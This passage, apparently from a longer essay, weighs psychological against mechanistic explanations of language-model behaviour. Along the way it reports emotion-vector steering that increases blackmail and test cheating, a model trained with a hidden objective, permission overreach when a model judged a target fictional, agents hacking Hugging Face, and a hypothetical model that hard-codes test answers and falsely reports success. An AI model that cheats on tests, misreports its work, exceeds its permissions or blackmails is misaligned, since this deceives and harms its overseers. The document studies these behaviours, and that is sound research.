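Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. This is roughly what we would predict for a desperate person. Anger also had a recognisable effect. A little of it increased blackmail, but with a lot Claude told the whole company about the executive's affair and so lost its leverage. Steering towards "sad" and towards "happy" both reduced blackmail, which a simpler theory that negative emotions make Claude behave worse would not have predicted.

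In the adding task, the "desperate" vector could lead Claude to cheat without any desperation showing in what it wrote. An observer would not have predicted the cheating from Claude's tone, but might have by monitoring the vector.

However, Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state that persists through a conversation. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the Assistant. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting mood, including moods the speaker was hiding. It did well above chance on conversations like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. If Claude tracks a mood, it may do so by looking back at earlier text when needed. Describing the Assistant as desperate may therefore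 help predict its next paragraph but not its behaviour an hour later.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Goldenberg questions whether these states should be called "functional emotions", the name Sofroniew and colleagues gave them without claiming that Claude feels anything. An emotion changes what an animal pays attention to, how quickly it decides and what it is motivated to do. Goldenberg argues that Claude's vectors alter its output without reorganising its processing in this way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats Sofroniew and colleagues' study as strong evidence for concepts of emotion, but not for complete artificial emotions. These criticisms seem right about the word "emotion", but they do not weaken the predictions about blackmail and cheating.

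### Did the researchers assume the vocabulary?

Sofroniew and colleagues produced a vector for each of 171 human words. A critic could object that the method would have produced a vector for almost any word, so a vector for "desperate" doesn't show that desperation is one of the model's own categories. The same objection applies to persona vectors. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, extracts them using written definitions, and its definition of "evil" already includes malice, hatred and satisfaction in human pain.

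The similarities between the vectors do little to answer this question. The vectors differ mainly in whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, and then roughly in how intense it is, as in many psychological theories. But the researchers point out that a simple analysis of the words might give the same pattern.

Their better reply is that the vectors affect behaviour. Steering with "desperate" increased blackmail and cheating, while steering with "calm" reduced both, which would be unlikely if "desperate" were just a label attached to an arbitrary direction. Steering can produce effects that don't reflect how a model normally works, as parasite features show. But across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector also tended to be more active in those where the unsteered model blackmailed more often, which suggests that the model uses something like it even without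 steering.

Causal effects show that a vector influences the model's behaviour, but not that researchers have given it the best name. Adding the "desperate" vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so the vector might represent pressure to act quickly rather than desperation. A researcher could test this by giving Claude one task that is urgent but cheerful, such as finishing the decorations before a surprise party, and another that is hopeless but has no deadline. If the vector were active only during the urgent task, "desperate" would be the wrong name for it.

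This objection applies less to Wang and colleagues' work, because they used the change in the model to choose which features to examine and named them afterwards. They still relied on human judgement about which answers were malicious, and they still had to describe the features in words that people understand. But the features controlling misalignment could have had no recognisable subject. The ones they found were related to villains and sarcasm, and they had not been testing for sarcasm.

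## Which level of description suits which question about a language model?

Calling a model malicious or desperate has helped researchers predict what it will do, but such psychological terms are much less useful for explaining some of models' mistakes. For example, models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A person who believed that would probably be bad at arithmetic in general, so attributing the belief to a model misleads us about what else it will get wrong.

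### Strange mistakes

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to how numbers reach the model. The model often receives 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". If it compares the last tokens, it will pick 9.11, because 11 is larger than 9. This explanation predicts the same mistake for similar pairs, but models don't always make it. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on five pairs of decimals. The model wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8, but compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly.

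Llama always compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly when the prompt was laid out as "Q:" and "A:", and always correctly in a plainer layout. Sandoval corrected the mistake by copying the output of the attention components in the tenth layer from a run with the plainer layout into a run with the "Q:" and "A:" layout. Copying everything in a layer produced gibberish, and copying one attention component did nothing, so even a mechanistic repair has to be made at the right scale. The repair worked in all 1,000 trials, but the model was set to choose its most likely token every time, so this was close to repeating one trial. The repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair that caused errors.

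Some mechanistic explanations predict what a wrong answer will look like better than psychological descriptions do. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added several numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors involved a single wrong digit, often not the last one. People who lose count of a long list, by contrast, are usually off by a few. We would expect the model's errors if it represents each digit separately, but not if it has only a rough sense of the total's size.

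Newer models make similar errors. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes tests in which models counted the items in long lists. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model, was sometimes off by exactly 100 while getting the last digit right. Tests that varied how it had to write the number didn't explain the error, so the slip probably happens earlier, perhaps in the model's written reasoning. Handling digits separately would explain the form of these errors, but not which lists cause them.

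Researchers can also use the training objective to predict a model's errors. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule was the same. Researchers had predicted this kind of difference because the model was trained to produce probable text.

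The usual explanation for why language models miscount the r's in "strawberry" is that they receive the word as one or more tokens rather than as letters. This predicts trouble with spelling in general, but not which words will cause it or what the wrong answer will be. A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the founders of a group that builds tools for inspecting models, gives a more specific explanation of why a Llama model found no r's in "berry". The reader noticed that neurons related to Indian currency were active ("Rs" is short for rupees), suppressed them, and got the right answer. This is only one anecdote, but asking what the model believed about berries would not have led anyone to that explanation.

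Researchers can occasionally predict a language model's mistake from its activations. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports on small models that learned to solve artificial school maths problems. Probes could detect some mistakes before the model had written the first step of its solution, because its activations already encoded a quantity as ready to calculate when it wasn't. The psychological description "it misunderstood the problem" only describes the error afterwards.

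Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, made a different sort of mistake when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It said yes in its reasoning, but then answered that the equation was incorrect, immediately corrected itself, and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. This explanation involves no circuit, but it predicts that the model will reject "3 + 5 = 9" without reversing its answer and will have no trouble when asked for the sum.

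### Questionnaires

Psychologists measure traits by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I worry a lot". Giving a language model the same questionnaire is easy, but interpreting its score is harder. In 2023, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave survey questions to many language models and found that the order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers. Many of the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out such preferences, the answers became close to random.

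For those models, a preference for one letter predicted the answers better than any opinion did. Newer models may be steadier, and people's survey answers also depend on wording, so the result doesn't rule out stable traits in language models. But anyone attributing a trait to a model should first check that its answers follow the content of the options when the options are reordered.

A model's answers should also agree with one another. If P(A) is the probability that a model gives to some event, then

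P(A) + P(not A) − 1

should be zero. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's answers to questions of this kind were systematically off, in much the same way as people's are. They also report that models choosing between gambles behaved almost perfectly rationally when they reasoned in writing first, but erratically when they didn't. So there may be no single answer to how a model feels about risk, and a useful description would have to include whether it reasons before choosing.

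### Can the character be badly rendered?

Marks and colleagues argue that unhuman mistakes needn't count against the persona selection model, even though it describes the Assistant as a human-like character, because an author who doesn't know how many r's are in "strawberry" can't write a character who counts them correctly. On their view, a strange mistake would be evidence against the account only if the text served some purpose other than portraying the character, as when an author chooses the digits in a story to send readers a coded message.

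This reply is reasonable when the model doesn't know the answer, but sometimes it does. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested small open models on comparing numbers written in different notations. The best was right only 70% of the time, and the worst did no better than chance. Two older models nearly always chose whichever number came second. Yet simple classifiers could recover the correct comparison from the activations of models that went on to state it wrongly, so those models had the information and failed to use it. Llama's trouble with 9.8 and 9.11 poses a similar problem for this reply. The chat layout should bring out the knowledgeable Assistant, but Llama was wrong 95% of the time in that layout.

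Persona theorists can still say that the model knows the answer but can't get it into the character's speech. But if they can say this about every mistake, no mistake could count against their view. They could avoid this problem by making predictions. If strange mistakes come from limited ability, they should become rarer as models improve, and they shouldn't serve a purpose that the Assistant doesn't have. If a model miscounted mainly when doing so would keep a user talking for longer, and otherwise counted correctly, limited ability would be a poor explanation.

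### When behaviour leaves the state open

In other cases, more than one psychological description fits the behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and other colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. The model had learned about faults in the systems that score answers during training, and it gave answers it expected those systems to favour, such as recipes with unnecessary chocolate. The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

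The successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, although their result is often cited as a success for looking inside models. All three had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. A team that finds documents about faulty scoring systems in the data can guess the objective without interpreting any activations. The other group had only one team, so its failure may also have been partly bad luck.

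Internal tools did less well in later tests. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers train behaviours such as flattery or deferring to users into models, then train the models not to confess. An AI agent then tries to identify the behaviours. Tools that read activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, but made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The best tools that used only the models' behaviour did better than any that read activations.

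The value of internal access also depends on what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases in medical settings. All three internal tools helped to uncover biases about race, but steering made it harder to uncover biases about age. Audits based on behaviour succeeded more often when the model stated its bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Behavioural audits therefore work best on models that state their biases, but auditors have more reason to worry about models that don't.

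Behaviour is also ambiguous when a model may suspect a test. MINT Research's newsletter *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports on a simulated security exercise in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 exceeded its permissions in 10% of runs, each time after reasoning that its target was fictional. We could describe the model as reckless, or as careful except when it thinks a target is fictional. Both descriptions fit the exercise, but they imply different behaviour towards a target that the model recognises as real. Even the second isn't very reassuring, since the model could mistake a real target for a fictional one.

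The evidence here is the model's written reasoning, which may not have caused its behaviour, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed. Internal measurements can add an independent check. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic builds probes for traits such as deception and for awareness of being tested, and monitors them in its pre-release audits. Researchers can also suppress the representation of "this is fictional", as they did in the study of Claude's workspace. If a model then exceeds its permission just as often, its suspicion probably made little difference. If it does so much less often, "it thought it was a game" helps explain the behaviour and is not just an excuse.

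### Explaining an incident by motives

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, led an investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explained the agents' conduct by what the agents were trying to find out, mainly how the test's scoring system worked.

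The agents may instead have wanted the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal them. The motive affects what a developer should do next. Keeping the answers somewhere safer would remove the agents' reason for breaking in if they wanted the answers, but might not if they wanted to understand the scoring.

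Even a complete and accurate report, listing every activation and command, would have given readers no reason to group different actions by different agents as parts of one inquiry if it had been purely mechanistic. Readers also couldn't have learned from it what the agents would probably have tried if their route had been blocked. A mechanist could find out by blocking the route and running the agents again, but there are countless ways to change the test, and the investigators' account of the motive suggests which ones are worth trying.

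The explanation by motives also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on what the agents wrote. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators had too much text to analyse by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk says the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning and calls it "very credulous". Measuring the models' internals could help check whether the aims agents write down are the ones that guide them.

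The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to ask how an agent's motives arose from its training. This question needs a different kind of description from the question of why the agent acted. "It was trying to understand the scoring" explains the action, but a developer who wants to keep the next model from trying this needs to know what training rewarded.

### Why did the model cheat?

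To see how to choose between descriptions, suppose a developer asks a model for a program that plans delivery routes. The project folder contains 20 test cases with their expected answers. The model writes a program that recognises those 20 cases and returns the stored answers. The model then reports that every test has passed.

"Why did the model cheat?" can mean several things, so it helps to specify the comparison. If the developer wants to know why the model cheated instead of admitting that it was stuck, the answer will probably involve what it took the task to be and what it was trying to achieve. If she wants to know why this version cheats when the previous one didn't, she should look for a change in training. Neither explanation covers why the program stores the answers in a table rather than a long series of "if" statements, which may depend only on what similar code usually looks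 like.

Which description is useful also depends on what she can change. If she only uses the model, she can rewrite her instructions, and a psychological description is a good guide to what to write. For example, if the model cheated because it thought that only the test results mattered, she can tell it that an honest failure is acceptable. The company that trains the model can stop rewarding programs that pass by cheating, which requires a description of the training. Engineers who run the model can monitor or steer its activations, but they need to know which ones matter.

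Next, she can test for what Woodward calls conditional irrelevance, which means that the lower-level details make no further difference once the higher-level state is fixed. Suppose the model cheats in 60% of runs when her instructions imply that only the test results count. She rewords the instructions, renames the files and switches to another programming language, and the rate stays between 57% and 63%. "It thinks only the results count" then seems to capture what affects the cheating. But if the rate falls to 15% when she moves the same instructions to a different part of the prompt, the description leaves out something that affects it.

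This check works only if she has some evidence, apart from the cheating, that the model's state stayed the same. She could ask it in separate runs what it thinks she wants, or use a probe that researchers have tested on other tasks. Otherwise, whenever the cheating rate changed, she could say that the belief had changed too, and no result could show that the description was wrong.

The description should also work in new conditions, preferably ones where a rival predicts something else. The model may be trying to get past the tests by whatever means are available. Or it may have picked up a narrower habit during training, of copying expected answers whenever it sees them. These explanations agree about the delivery program but not about some other cases:

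| New condition | If it is trying to get past the tests | If it copies answers out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| The task is easy and the answers are visible | Usually solves the task | Copies the answers |
| The task is too hard and the answers are hidden, but it can edit the tests | May edit the tests | Leaves the tests alone |
| A person will check how the program works | Cheats less, or hides it better | Copies the answers as before |

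If a language model copies answers even when the task is easy, describing its goals adds little, and the developer would do better to hide the answers. Hiding them won't be enough if the model starts editing the tests.

When neither description predicts the results, a lower-level one is needed. The experiments with emotion vectors showed why this can be necessary, since steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more even when its writing stayed calm. If the vector also failed to predict new cases, an engineer could look for the circuit that connects it to the cheating. This search is unnecessary if a simpler description already predicts the behaviour.

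### Other ways of choosing a level

Ku and colleagues offer a scheme based on Marr's levels. They use the training objective to study the problem a model solves, error patterns and similarity judgements to study its algorithms, and analyses of neurons and circuits to study how the network carries them out. The scheme is a useful guide to methods, but a description like "it was trying to get past the tests" has no obvious place in it, because Marr's levels weren't designed for beliefs and desires.

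In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly finds that three common descriptions of language models each leave something out. Calling a model a next-token predictor describes the pressure that shaped it but not what resulted, much as "gravity acting on water" doesn't explain the shape of a river system. Studies of circuits explain particular behaviours but don't together explain the whole model. Descriptions borrowed from human cognition struggle to explain why a superficial change to a task can make a model fail. Kelly concludes that researchers need a theory at a middle level, and suggests treating models as systems that compress the patterns in human language. The criticisms are mostly fair, but the proposal seems too general to predict whether a model will copy the answers in a folder. The questions about cheating also differ enough to suggest that no single level would answer them all.

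*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* classifies explanations by their level of organisation, the kind of analysis they use, the period of time they cover, and how widely they generalise. Time is a helpful addition to Marr's levels. Explanations of how a model produced one answer and of how it acquired a habit over months of training can both describe circuits, but they support different interventions.

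Other researchers would start from behaviour, as Krakauer and colleagues recommended for neuroscience. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) compares searching a network for structure without a good description of its behaviour to doing organic chemistry without knowing any biology. The search is possible, but there are too many places to look. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that varying a model's prompts is a behavioural science in its own right. One of their examples is the discovery, made without studying circuits, that adding "let's think step by step" to a question improved models' answers.

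Holtzman and Tan also say that language models are easier to study than people because observation doesn't affect them. Mythos 5's reasoning about fictional targets makes that hard to accept. If the developer tests whether her model cheats by giving it more and more artificial tasks, it may behave well because it has noticed that they are tests, and she might not be able to tell this from its answers alone.
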